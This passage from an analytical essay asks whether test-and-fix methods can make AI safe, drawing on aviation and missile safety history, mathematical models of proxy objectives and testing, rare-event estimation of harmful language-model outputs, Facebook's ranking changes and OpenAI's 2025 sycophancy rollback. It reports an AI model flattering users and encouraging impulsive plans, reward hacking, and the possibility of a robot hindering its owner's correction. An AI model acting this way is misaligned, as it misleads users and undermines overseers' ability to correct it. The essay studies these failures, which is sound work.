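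*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, describes what went wrong. MCAS acted on the reading of one sensor, although the aircraft had two. Boeing analyzed how failures might combine, then changed MCAS during flight tests without repeating the analysis. When MCAS activated unexpectedly in a simulator, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond and called the result catastrophic. Federal guidance assumes that pilots respond within four seconds. Boeing still relied on airline pilots to handle such activations, although most of them did not know that MCAS existed.

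On 28 October 2018, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight to Jakarta. A third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit told the crew how to cut the power to the tail control, and they landed safely. The captain reported several warnings to the mechanics but didn't mention this remedy. The next day's crew, who never learned how to stop MCAS, countered it more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people aboard.

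The FAA reminded pilots of the emergency procedure within eight days and expected a software repair by July 2019. In December, its analysts estimated that without the repair, a fleet of 4,800 aircraft would have more than 15 fatal crashes over its 30-year life, assuming that 99 pilots in 100 responded correctly. The FAA let the MAX keep flying, and Boeing delivered nearly 150 more. In March 2019, another faulty sensor triggered MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, which crashed and killed 157 people.

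Spread evenly over those aircraft and years, the forecast implies less than a 2% chance of a second crash in those five months, since fewer than 400 of the aircraft were flying. The committee's staff explained the discrepancy by saying that the analysts had greatly overestimated how well pilots would respond. That is more convincing than very bad luck, though bad luck is possible.

The test-and-fix loop was therefore running when the second aircraft crashed. The FAA knew about the failure and had a good idea of its cause, and Boeing was working on the repair. People died because officials thought it was safe enough to wait for the repair. Regulators then grounded the MAX, which stopped the crashes, and further safety problems emerged while it was out of service.

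Stricter rules might not fully prevent this. Downer argues in *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety* that regulators can demand more scrutiny for new designs than for light modifications, but can never perfectly define a light modification. Somebody has to judge which changes count as light, often while a competitor is selling a similar aircraft. Downer thinks that engineers at companies like Boeing used to make these judgements well, and that Boeing has since lost some of that culture. If so, even a very long safety record can't guarantee that the people who produced it will keep doing what worked.

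### Why the Air Force gave up fly-fix-fly

Between 1952 and 1966, the US Air Force lost 7,715 aircraft, and 8,547 people died. The Air Force blamed pilots for most of the accidents. The usual approach to safety was *fly-fix-fly*, in which investigators found out why an aircraft had crashed, engineers prevented it from happening again, and the fix eventually became part of the standards for new designs. Leveson thinks this approach is very effective for airliners because their basic design changes so slowly.

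Ballistic missiles had no pilots, so their accidents could not be blamed on pilot error. Within 18 months of the Atlas F missile entering service, four of the 71 had blown up in their silos during tests. In one case, engineers had designed the silo's lift to raise a fuelled missile for launch but had not considered how to lower it again. The mechanism held until the last five feet, when the missile dropped and exploded, widening the silo from 40 feet to about 100.

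Investigators found so many faults in the design that the Air Force retired the whole system instead of paying for the repairs. Fly-fix-fly also had a drawback besides cost. It is good at preventing a repeat of an accident, but with nuclear weapons the Department of Defense could not accept even the first one. O'Reilly's *The History of System Safety* describes nuclear weapons and spacecraft as systems that "had to be first-time safe".

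The Air Force turned to *system safety*, in which engineers look for hazards during design and try to remove them before first use. It published its first system safety specification in 1962, and the Minuteman missile became the first weapon whose contract required a formal system safety programme. One method developed for such systems is the *fault tree*, in which an engineer starts with an accident, such as an unintended launch, and works backwards to the combinations of events that could cause it.

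The 1962 specification also ranked the remedies. Designers were to reduce a hazard through the design itself where they could. Where they couldn't, they were to add safety devices, then warnings, and only then special procedures. Boeing's approach to MCAS relied mainly on special procedures.

The Air Force Safety Agency's *Air Force System Safety Handbook* (2000) describes a hazard that one engineer found in a helicopter. If a radar circuit lost voltage, the system would command the aircraft to fly at zero altitude without warning the pilot. The engineer knew that two types of aeroplane used the same system and checked with the people responsible for them. The aircraft stopped flying certain low-level missions until engineers corrected the fault.

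The benefit of this approach is hard to measure because nobody can count the accidents it prevents. The handbook compares two Navy fighters with similar missions. The F-14, whose airframe had a formal system safety programme, had 5.77 accidents from material failures per 100,000 flight hours, while the older F-4, which had no such programme, had 9.52. The handbook notes that newer technology and other differences may explain part of the gap.

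Analysis also misses problems, especially those that arise when working parts are combined. *An Introduction to System Safety* (Leveson, 2013) gives the example of Mars Polar Lander, a probe that NASA lost in 1999. Every component met its specification, but the software that shut down the descent engines did not work properly with the sensors in the landing legs.

Relying on past accidents can miss new causes of failure. In 1999, a Titan rocket left a military satellite in a useless orbit, at a cost of more than $1.2 billion. The risk analysis had considered only problems from previous launches, and the software step that failed had never caused one.

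### Small mistakes and late repairs

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky defended trial and error in *Searching for Safety* (1988) against people who wanted to forbid a new technology until its makers had shown it would do no harm. He thought people discover most dangers by trying things, so a society that allows no small mistakes does not learn to cope with large ones. It also gives up the safety that new technology can bring. If a regulator holds back a drug for several years to rule out side effects, patients may die of the disease in the meantime.

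Wildavsky preferred *resilience*, the ability to recover from surprises, to *anticipation*, the attempt to prevent harm in advance. But he accepted anticipation where people can predict a danger and know what to do about it. An accidental missile launch fits this exception well, since people knew it would be a disaster without having to see one. His argument works best when mistakes are small and many people are trying different things. When the Comet lost its certificate, for example, it was a disaster for de Havilland, but airlines could instead buy the jets that Boeing and others were developing.

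The British scholar David Collingridge also favoured learning from mistakes but doubted that people could usually correct them in time. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), he set out what became known as the *Collingridge dilemma*. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but can't foresee its effects. By the time they know the effects, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. Leaded petrol and the 737 both fit this pattern. The 737's low frame was a sensible choice in the 1960s and became a problem when engines grew larger, but by then airlines had built their fleets and training around the aircraft.

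Collingridge advised favouring technologies that are easy to correct and keeping alternatives available. This goes further than LeCun's rule that an AI's objective must be updatable. A company that could update its model in an afternoon might still be unwilling to, because thousands of customers have built products that rely on how it behaves.

### What the analogies leave out

The record gives Pinker and LeCun good evidence that engineers can make a complicated machine safe without first having a complete theory. De Havilland's engineers did not understand fatigue in pressurised cabins well enough, and the industry learned about it from their failure. As LeCun says, aircraft became extraordinarily reliable through decades of such corrections. Governments and investigators also did much of this corrective work, which supports Pinker's view that the designers' wisdom is only part of what keeps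 people safe.

LeCun's turbojet comparison leaves out how little aircraft makers were willing to change their designs. If AI developers followed their example, they would keep nearly the same model for many years while its rarer faults showed up in use, and would adopt new methods only after others had tried them at length. The leading companies instead replace their models within months. They may have good reasons, but they can't expect the reliability that airlines got from designs that changed so little.

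Both men's analogies leave out ballistic missiles. Pinker has complained that people who worry about AI ignore the history of technology, but that history includes missile engineers who demanded an analysis before first use because some possible accidents were too serious to wait for and learn from. These engineers didn't oppose testing, and they learned what they could from the Atlas explosions.

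AI developers could adopt this requirement more easily than the method behind it. Engineers could draw a fault tree for a missile because they had designed its parts and knew what each one was for. Nobody individually designs the billions of numbers inside a language model, and researchers understand only some of what those numbers do. Developers can still draw a fault tree for the systems they design around the model, such as its sandbox, permissions and off switch.

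## What mathematical models say about correction and testing

Test-and-fix has worked under some conditions and failed under others in the history of aircraft and missiles. Mathematical models describe a much simpler world, but they let researchers state such conditions exactly. Researchers have used them to work out when a designer has to change a bad objective, how many corrections a learning machine may need, and how little a clean test record can prove.

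### A proxy that helps before it harms

Suppose a person has 16 units of a resource to divide among four goods, and the value of any division is the sum of the square roots:

V = √a + √b + √c + √d

Because of the square roots, an extra unit of a good adds less value when the person already has a lot of it. A robot manages the resource, but its proxy includes only √a + √b. The division starts at (1, 1, 7, 7). Each month the robot moves one unit from the third good to the first, and one from the fourth to the second.

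| Month | Division | Proxy score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 1, 7, 7) | 2.00 | 7.29 |
| 3 | (4, 4, 4, 4) | 4.00 | 8.00 |
| 6 | (7, 7, 1, 1) | 5.29 | 7.29 |
| 7 | (8, 8, 0, 0) | 5.66 | 5.66 |

For three months the robot makes the person better off, because the first two goods were scarce. An owner who stops the robot at that point keeps the whole gain. By month six the gain is gone, and the loss in the seventh month alone is more than twice the gain from the first three. The proxy score rises throughout, so the owner can't tell from it when to stop the robot.

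Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove that this pattern is general. They assume that resources are limited, that the proxy omits at least one thing the person values, and that pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to a result that is either impossible or undesirable. The last assumption tends to hold when each additional unit of a good is worth less than the one before. Under these assumptions, a robot that keeps optimizing the same proxy will eventually take the person below any given level of value, provided at least one omitted good can fall far enough. This holds whichever optimization method the robot uses.

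The theorem depends heavily on the last condition, and it is most worrying for people who already have a good deal to lose. In the example, no good can fall below zero, so the value never falls below 5.66. If the owner had started with all 16 units in the third good, the starting value would have been only 4, and even the robot's final division would have been an improvement.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a system that recommends content. Its designer cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but can include only two of them in the proxy. They tried every pair, and each time continued optimization eventually left the designer worse off than at the start.

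### Changing the proxy in time

The same paper then lets the person look at the state of the world at regular intervals and either keep the proxy, replace it or switch the robot off.

Without further assumptions, the safest choice is to switch the robot off immediately, because it might destroy most of the diversity for a tiny increase in revenue before the first check. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that the robot is *efficient*, meaning that it gives up a good its objective omits only to gain more of one its objective counts.

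A simple rule then works. The person includes in the proxy the goods for which a small increase would add the most value for the resources it takes, and updates the list as these figures change. At the start of the budget example, a little more of the first or second good adds value at a rate of 0.5 per unit, against 0.19 for the third or fourth, so the original proxy is right at that point. After month three the order reverses, and the owner should replace the first and second goods in the proxy with the third and fourth.

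Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that an owner who follows this rule gains in every period, as long as the robot does not change the world too much between checks. The guarantee ends when a little more of any good at the top of the list would be worth the same to the owner. In the budget example this happens at (4, 4, 4, 4), which is also the best possible division.

The outcome depends on how often the owner checks. An owner who checks every month can stop the robot at the peak. Checking every six months finds the value back where it started, and checking once a year finds it at 5.66. If the robot worked ten times as fast, it would do all its damage in about three weeks, and monthly checks would also be too late. This is a numerical example of Bengio's point about lost reaction time.

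The proof supports much of what LeCun wants, since the owner never has to write down a complete objective. The owner must still be able to replace the proxy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that the robot must not hinder this, but Russell's coffee robot might.

The owner also has to observe the goods that the proxy leaves out, which is difficult because designers often omit things they can't measure. Advertising revenue is easy to count, but a community's well-being is extremely hard to measure. The owner only needs to sense when well-being has become the more urgent problem, which is easier than writing a formula for it but still much harder than reading a revenue figure.

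A later paper, *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, focuses on how capable a robot is rather than how long it optimizes. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) accept that most known reward hacking has been harmless and that designers can typically fix it by changing the objective. They then consider an objective that nobody changes and that scores only outcomes, however the agent achieves them.

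One of the paper's examples is a coding agent that maintains the software for an energy grid. An agent that made random changes would probably do little damage, since it would need some skill even to get its changes accepted. An extremely capable agent could find the highest-scoring of a vast number of outcomes. To ensure this outcome was safe, the designer would have to supply an impractically large amount of information about what people want. Under the paper's assumptions, such an agent tends to cause a catastrophe.

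Marklund and colleagues also prove that limiting the agent's capability by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and still produces something valuable. This supports keeping each step small. But the theorem does not specify the right limit for a real system, so a company would still have to find it by other means.

### How many mistakes a corrected learner makes

Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that an owner's repeated corrections to a machine can eventually end.

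In one model, a machine carries out a series of tasks for the same person. Each task has a stated goal, such as parking a car, but the person also has unstated standards that apply to every task, such as not boxing in the neighbours' cars. The machine proposes a way to do each task. If the proposal falls short of the best one by more than a tolerance ε, the person counts a mistake and demonstrates the right behaviour.

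The machine keeps track of all the standards that fit the corrections so far and acts on the one in the middle of the range. A correction shows on which side of the middle the person's real standards lie, so the machine can discard the other side. The range shrinks by at least a fixed proportion each time, and it can't shrink past the real standards. The number of mistakes, M, therefore has a limit. If the standards consist of d separate weights, for example one for courtesy and another for comfort, then

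M ≤ 2d(d + 1) × ln(4√d / ε)

With 10 weights and a tolerance of 0.1, the machine makes at most about 1,065 mistakes. Making the tolerance ten times stricter raises that limit only to about 1,570, but using 100 weights at the original tolerance raises it to about 121,000. The limit therefore depends much more on how many things the person cares about than on how precise the machine must be. Amin and colleagues prove that some of the increase from adding weights is unavoidable, because in the worst case any method's mistakes grow at least in proportion to the number of weights.

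These limits are for the least helpful sequence of tasks, so a real machine might need far fewer corrections. It would also learn much faster if it could design its own tasks. Each demonstration could then halve the range of possible values for every weight at once, and about seven demonstrations would determine each weight to within 0.01. This is a strong argument for testing deliberately rather than waiting for mistakes to turn up in use.

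The proof assumes a human supervisor who notices every shortfall larger than the tolerance and knows what the machine should have done. If a person overlooks a bad choice, Amin and colleagues write, "arguably it should not be treated as a mistake". That is reasonable for a slightly crooked parking job, but much less so for code with a hidden security hole, which can cause harm even if nobody notices it. The supervisor's standards must also stay the same throughout, although people often change their minds once they see the results.

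Judging a single attempt is harder still, because a bad method can succeed by chance. In the paper's method for this case, the person checks each action and demonstrates what to do from the point where the machine went wrong. The machine learns from these corrections in batches. The limit on mistakes now grows roughly with 1/ε², so making the tolerance ε ten times stricter requires around a hundred times as many corrections.

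The limit also gives no information about when the mistakes will happen. A machine could complete a million tasks without error and then make its next mistake on a task unlike any of the others. The mathematics assumes that there is always a next task, however bad the last mistake was.

### What experts do with a few attempts

Real designers are less reliable than the ones in these proofs. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) describes a survey in which 92% of 24 reinforcement learning practitioners had designed their latest reward function by trial and error. The researchers then watched 30 people with training or research experience in the field use this method.

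The task was very simple. An agent lived on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. It was meant to spend as many of its 200 steps as possible not hungry, but it could eat only when it wasn't thirsty, and it became thirsty at random. Each participant had an hour to choose a learning algorithm, its settings and the rewards for the four combinations of hungry or fed and thirsty or not.

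Participants tried about four reward functions each, and 53% submitted one that did not encode the task, meaning that an agent following it perfectly would do something other than stay fed. When the food and water were in neighbouring corners, 83% of the rewards were correct, compared with 47% when they were in opposite corners.

Most of the errors occurred because participants scored each situation by how good it was, without considering how the scores would add up over time. One participant gave 1 point for being fed and not thirsty, and 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, since being hungry is worse. But an agent could collect 0.3 points at every step by standing at the water, and its best strategy under this reward was to keep drinking forever.

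One point for each step without hunger would have worked, and the available algorithms could learn from it. But 97% of participants wrote something more elaborate.

Booth and colleagues also found that trial and error can fit a reward too closely to one learning method. Of the 22 participants who tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easy layouts, 15 had earlier tried a reward that did much better under at least one standard algorithm. One of them submitted a reward that scored about 1,000 with a particular algorithm after trying one that scored about 138,000 with it. In a separate experiment, the researchers tested 5,196 reward functions under different settings of the same learning algorithm. A reward's rank under one setting was almost no guide to its rank under another. A developer's test results may therefore hold only for the training method used, and the developer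 may have to start again if the method changes.

The 53% figure probably overstates how badly experts do in their own work. Participants had only an hour and could earn a bonus for training a successful agent, not for writing a correct reward. The study also used a single toy problem. But real tasks have far more than four numbers to get wrong, and designers usually can't calculate the perfect strategy to check their reward against.

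### What a clean test record proves

After a correction, developers test the system again and hope to see no failures. The value of a clean record depends on its length. Suppose a fault appears with probability p on each trial, independently of the others. The chance of getting through n trials without seeing it is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest p that a clean record leaves plausible, set this chance at 5%:

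(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

After n trials without a failure, a tester can conclude with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 3/n. For example, 300 clean trials are enough to rule out a failure rate above 1%, but not a rate of 0.5%.

The rule is practical for a vacuum cleaner. But critical systems on airliners may fail no more than once in a billion hours, so the rule requires three billion hours of testing without a failure, which would take a single computer about 342,000 years. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) make a similar calculation for software that may fail no more than once in a billion ten-hour flights. Testers running 10,000 copies at once would wait 114 years on average to see a single failure.

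Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, also asked whether fixing bugs as they were found would avoid the problem. In one program, the chance of failure on each input fell from 98% after the first repair to less than 0.1% after the sixth. If the trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the standard for aircraft, and the 23rd would take about 340,000 years to appear.

*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) explains why testing and fixing software brings diminishing returns. Testers first find and remove the faults that often cause errors. The remaining faults cause errors less often, so they take longer to find. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and the only way to gain confidence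 that it hasn't is another long period of use without failure.

They offer another way to read a clean record. Someone who knows nothing else about a program, and has seen it run for t hours without failing, should put the chance that it will run for another s hours at

t / (t + s)

After 1,000 good hours there is an even chance of another 1,000, but only a 1% chance of another 99,000.

Littlewood and Strigini accept that people who trust some systems more than this can have good reasons. A design may be simple enough to analyse, or differ only slightly from one with a long service record, as with airliners. But most of the confidence has to come from these reasons, since any practical amount of testing adds little. The paper cites a guideline for British nuclear power stations under which designers could never assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands.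 A plant that needed to be safer than that had to have separate protection that did not depend on the software.

A chatbot is different because it gets so much use. If people ask it a billion questions a day and a fault appears once in a million answers, the fault will appear about 1,000 times a day. A test with 10,000 questions would miss it 99% of the time. To show that the rate was below one in a million, testers would need three million answers without the fault, and the public asks that many questions in a little over four minutes.

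This favours iterative deployment, if somebody recognises the bad answers. The approach is sensible for a fault that makes a chatbot rude, but if the fault helps someone make a weapon, even the first day of learning from deployment does too much harm.

### Estimating failures too rare to see

Researchers can use the probabilities a language model assigns to each token to calculate how likely a particular harmful answer is, without waiting for the model to give it. This helps testers get around the 3/n rule.

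Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used this to predict how a model would behave under many more requests than they had tested. For each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, they had a language model write as many as 100,000 requests for instructions. They then calculated the chance that each request would produce a specific harmful answer. Most of the chances were tiny, but the largest grew in a regular way as the number of requests increased.

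Suppose, for illustration, that the most dangerous of 100 requests has a one in 10⁸ chance of producing the harmful answer, and the most dangerous of 1,000 has a one in 10⁴ chance. Increasing the number of requests tenfold has halved the exponent. If the pattern holds, the most dangerous of 10,000 requests will have a one in 100 chance, and the most dangerous of 100,000 a one in 10 chance. The researchers fitted a line of this kind to the ten highest probabilities in a small test and extended it to larger numbers of requests.

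Of the misuse forecasts that extrapolated from 900 requests to 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten of the true figure. Over a wider range of tests of the most dangerous request, 72% were that close, and 34% of the forecasts were too low. Forecasts that are too low are more dangerous than those that are too high, because they give developers false confidence.

The method improves on counting failures because it can reveal the risk of a failure that no test has yet produced. But Jones and colleagues tested it only up to a thousandfold increase in the number of requests, and public use may involve millions of times more requests than a test. They also drew the test requests and the later requests from the same source, whereas real users change their requests when the first attempt fails and find new uses for a system as it improves.

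Asking each question only once can also make a test misleading. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave several small models 313 harmful requests without trying to bypass their safety training. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most probable next piece of text, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When the researchers randomly sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer.

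Drawing 10,000 answers to every question takes a lot of computation, so the researchers used *importance sampling*. They altered the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, collected answers from this unsafe version, and corrected for the alteration. For example, suppose 50 out of 500 answers are harmful, and each is 1,000 times more likely under the unsafe version than under the original. The estimate for the original model is then 50/500 divided by 1,000, or one in 10,000. Direct sampling would need 10 to 20 times as many answers to give an equally good estimate.

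Other researchers are refining these methods. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) applies importance sampling with agents in mind, because even a one-in-a-billion failure could happen often if a billion people each had agents running continuously. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample from the original model, without using an unsafe version, and keep shifting their effort to unfinished answers that look more likely to end badly.

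All these methods estimate how often a known kind of failure will happen, so somebody first has to decide what counts as harmful and write a test that recognises it. Angell and colleagues also found that harmless-looking changes in the wording of a request could change the estimated risk by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one request is a poor guide to the risk of similarly worded ones.

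### The chance of surviving every failure

A test-and-fix loop needs failures to learn from, and each one carries some risk. If each failure has a chance q of being unrecoverable, and the risks are independent, the chance of getting through k failures is

(1 − q)ᵏ

The chance of surviving all 20 failures is 82% if each carries a 1% risk and 12% if each carries a 10% risk. To have a 95% chance, people would need to keep the risk from each failure to about 1 in 390.

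The same calculation makes the limit on a corrected learner's mistakes less reassuring. If a machine with 10 weights made all 1,065 mistakes the limit allows, and each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being unrecoverable, the chance that none of them would be unrecoverable is about 34%.

People can improve their odds of survival by having fewer failures or making each one safer. If 20 failures carry a 10% risk each, halving either the number of failures or the risk raises the chance of survival from 12% to about 35%. Model organisms help because a failure in a laboratory carries less risk.

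A record of surviving failures is weak evidence that the risk is low. By the reasoning behind the 3/n rule, surviving 20 failures shows only that the average risk was below about 14%. To confirm a risk as low as 1 in 390 from the record alone, people would have to survive about 1,170 failures.

Nobody needs a track record to judge the risk of most past failures, because a robot that hides dirt under a rug plainly can't do irreparable damage to society. The dispute is about failures of more capable systems, where the risk may not stay constant. Suppose ten failures carry a risk of 0.1% each and the next ten carry 10% each. People would have a 99% chance of surviving the first ten, which would make their record look excellent, but only a 35% chance of surviving the next ten.

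## Do failures show themselves in use?

Millions of people use a popular chatbot, so even a very rare fault will soon appear. This helps only if somebody recognises the fault, works out its cause and gets it fixed before it does much harm. Facebook and OpenAI have both revised an AI objective after release, and enough of their internal reasoning is public to show how each failure was found. Facebook took years to correct a fault that its own staff had found within months. OpenAI withdrew a bad version of ChatGPT within days, but may have left a more serious problem unfixed.

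### From clicks to comments

Facebook's software scores each post whenever a user refreshes the news feed and puts the highest-scoring posts at the top. In its early years, the score depended largely on what people clicked, liked, commented on or shared. Publishers learned to get clicks by writing headlines that withheld the point of a story, and those clicks led the feed to show the story to more people. But when Facebook surveyed users, they preferred informative headlines 80% of the time, according to *News Feed FYI* (El-Arini and Tang, 2014). The company began checking whether people stayed on the page they had clicked on or came straight back to Facebook.

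Likes and comments missed things too, since someone may read every word about a serious news event without wanting to "like" it. In June 2015, Facebook therefore started to count how long people looked at a story. Its engineers realised that a user might spend ten seconds on a post only because of a slow connection, so they compared the time with what the same person spent on other posts (Yu and Tas, *Taking Into Account Time Spent on Stories*, 2015). The following April, the company added a prediction of how long a user would spend reading an article after clicking on it (Facebook, *More Articles You Want to Spend Time Viewing*, 2016).

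These were sensible repairs, and Facebook used surveys to compare its proxies with what people wanted. But clickbait kept coming back. Fortune (2016) noted that the remedy Facebook announced that August was very similar to the one from 2014, and Bilton (2017) reported another in May 2017. Publishers look for new ways to get clicks after a repair, unlike metal, which doesn't adapt when engineers change the shape of a window.

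### The 2018 objective

Facebook made a much larger change in January 2018. Mosseri (2018) announced in *Bringing People Closer Together* that the feed would favour posts likely to start conversations, especially between friends and family. Axios reported that the company would also stop using time spent on the platform as a measure of success. This was one of the revisions LeCun had in mind in 2019 when he offered Facebook as an example of people correcting an objective.

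Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, said that passively watching videos was worse for people than interacting with friends, and that he expected users to spend less time on the site. The company also had a commercial reason. Comments, likes and reshares had fallen during 2017, and staff feared that people might eventually stop using Facebook, according to internal documents described in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021).

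Facebook called the new objective *meaningful social interactions* and measured it in points. A like earned 1 point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text earned 5, and a substantial comment earned 30, with multipliers for how the people were connected. Without the multipliers, a photograph of a new baby that gets 1,000 likes earns 1,000 points. An insulting post about a politician that gets 100 likes, 50 angry reactions and 40 substantial comments earns 100 + 250 + 1,200 = 1,550 points, even if most of the comments come from people who hate it.

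Something like this soon happened. In the summer of 2018, many users told Facebook's data scientists in surveys that their feeds had got worse. That autumn Jonah Peretti, the head of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to the company that a divisive post about white people had received 16,000 comments, while articles about animals and self-care spread poorly. BuzzFeed had its own interest in the ranking, but Facebook's researchers were hearing much the same from political parties. In April 2019 they reported an estimate by one Polish party's social media team that the ranking change had shifted its posts from half negative to 80% negative.

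By the time LeCun gave his example that autumn, his colleagues had already documented serious faults in the new objective. Facebook had moved away from clicks and time spent, as he said, but to another proxy, which publishers and political parties had learned to exploit within months.

### A repair that waited for years

Facebook's staff traced part of the problem to particular weights in the ranking formula. *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021) reconstructs the history of the best-documented example, the "angry" emoji. From 2017, the ranking software counted each emoji reaction as five likes. One employee warned that favouring controversial posts could bring in more spam and clickbait. Facebook cut the weight to four in 2018, and the next year its data scientists confirmed that posts with many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation.

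In 2019, Facebook staff proposed lower weights for the riskier emojis, but the company dropped the worldwide version at the last minute. In 2020 it cut the weight of every emoji reaction to one and a half times that of a like, and that September it set the weight of "angry" to zero. Users then saw less misinformation and less graphic violence, and were as active on Facebook as before.

The improvement after September 2020 suggests that the angry emoji's weight made a real difference. The Cato Institute objected that people used "love" 25 to 30 times as often. At five points each, the 429 million angry reactions in a week would have added about 2 billion points, compared with 55 billion from "love" and 63 billion from likes. However, a ranking depends on which posts get the points, and angry reactions were much more common on the worst posts.

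Another fault was harder to see because it was in a safeguard. When Facebook's software judged that a post was harmful, it could halve the post's score. The average score was a few hundred, but in 2019 a data scientist discovered that scores had no upper limit and that a few posts scored as much as a billion. Half a billion was still enough to reach the top of the feed, so the safeguard failed on the posts with the highest scores.

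The way Facebook judged its repairs contributed a lot to the delay. The formula also favoured posts that people seemed likely to share or comment on as the posts passed down a long chain of users. Early tests showed that weakening this part reduced the spread of false content, and in spring 2020 Facebook weakened it for civic and health topics. According to a colleague's memo, Zuckerberg was willing to test a broader change but would not launch it if there was "a material tradeoff" with meaningful social interactions. He was judging the repair partly by the proxy that had caused the problem. In August 2021, nearly a year and a half later, Facebook said it was expanding tests of a similar change for political posts.

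Facebook's staff had noticed the failure and found much of the cause, so it was observable in a narrow sense. But the public and lawmakers, who could have put pressure on the company, learned most of the details only when the internal documents came out in 2021.

### Whether users are satisfied, and whether they are harmed

Later research supports the staff's suspicion that engagement is a poor guide to what people want. A 2025 paper by Smitha Milli and colleagues compared Twitter (now X) posts chosen by predicted engagement with posts chosen by date. Among the political posts, 62% of those chosen for engagement expressed anger, compared with 52% of those chosen by date. Users said the political posts chosen for engagement made them feel worse about their opponents, and they did not prefer these posts to the ones chosen by date. They slightly preferred the engagement-based posts overall,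 so engagement had some value as a proxy.

Lasting harm is more difficult to measure. During the 2020 US election, Andrew Guess and colleagues worked with Meta, Facebook's parent company, to switch thousands of Facebook users to a chronological feed for three months. These users spent less time on the site and saw less uncivil content, but they also saw more posts from untrustworthy sources, and their political attitudes hardly changed. This is good evidence against a large, quick effect on individual readers. It is weaker evidence about the effect on publishers and parties, because they were still writing for everyone else's ranked feed.

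Meta has since added other measures to its ranking. Its software still predicts whether people will comment, but Meta says it also surveys users on whether a post was "worth your time".

In 2026, courts began to find that social media had harmed young users. On 24 March, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million after deciding that the company had knowingly damaged children's mental health and had hidden what it knew about the sexual exploitation of children on Facebook and Instagram. The next day, a Los Angeles jury found that addictive design features of Instagram and YouTube had harmed a young woman (The Salt Lake Tribune, *Meta and YouTube found negligent in landmark social media addiction case*, 2026). Meta has appealed that verdict (ABC News, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict*, 2026).

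In August, the judge in the New Mexico case found that Meta's platforms were "a significant contributing cause" of a mental health crisis among the state's teenagers, Tech Policy Press reported. He ordered the company to pay another $567 million and introduce safeguards, including a limit of 90 hours a month for users under 18 (Huamani and Schuettler, 2026, *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta*). Meta says it will appeal. After the March verdicts, it argued that teenage mental health "cannot be linked to a single app" (quoted in Michigan Public, 2026, *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial*).

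The judge compared the harm to pollution from a factory. Russell had made a similar comparison in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, but added that governments can measure and tax air pollution fairly easily, whereas it is very hard to put a cost on manipulating what people believe and want.

The court findings concern children and many features of the platforms, so they do not establish that the 2018 objective caused the harm. The judge also left that objective in place. He said he could not order changes to the algorithm because of the First Amendment and Section 230, a law that protects platforms from liability for what users post, News From The States reported. Later in August, Meta agreed to pay nearly $17 billion and add child-safety measures to settle claims by other states, according to *Meta agrees to settle social media addiction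 case for up to $16.8B* (Clausen and Fernandez, 2026). The sum gives Meta a reason to look for such harm sooner, although a settlement is not a court finding.

### ChatGPT's flattering update

The fault in OpenAI's model came to light much faster. On 24 and 25 April 2025, the company released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. The new version was *sycophantic*, meaning that it tried too hard to please. It flattered people and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. Users complained, and by Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began a *rollback* to the previous version, which took about a day.

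OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that part of the cause was a change to the objective. Engineers had added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons beside ChatGPT's answers. This feedback is useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but people sometimes give a thumbs-up to an answer because it agrees with them. OpenAI believes that the new reward and several other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

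A little arithmetic shows how an extra reward can do this. Suppose the main reward gives a candid answer 0.6 and a flattering one 0.5, while the thumbs give them 0.5 and 0.8. If the thumbs make up a share w of the total, the candid answer's lead is

0.1 × (1 − w) − 0.3 × w = 0.1 − 0.4w

Candour wins as long as w is below a quarter. Above that, training favours flattery, although the main reward still prefers the candid answer.

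OpenAI's standard evaluations of the update generally looked good before its release, and so did a trial with a small number of users. But the company judged such trials by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, by which of two answers people preferred, and by how much they used the product. The trial therefore relied partly on the same kind of approval that the new reward had taught the model to seek, so a flattering model could be expected to do well in it.

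Some of the expert testers who chat with each new OpenAI model before release said this one felt slightly off. They mostly worried about its tone, and none explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI's staff had discussed that risk for some time, but the release process had no test for it. The company released the model because users in the trial liked it, and later called that decision "the wrong call".

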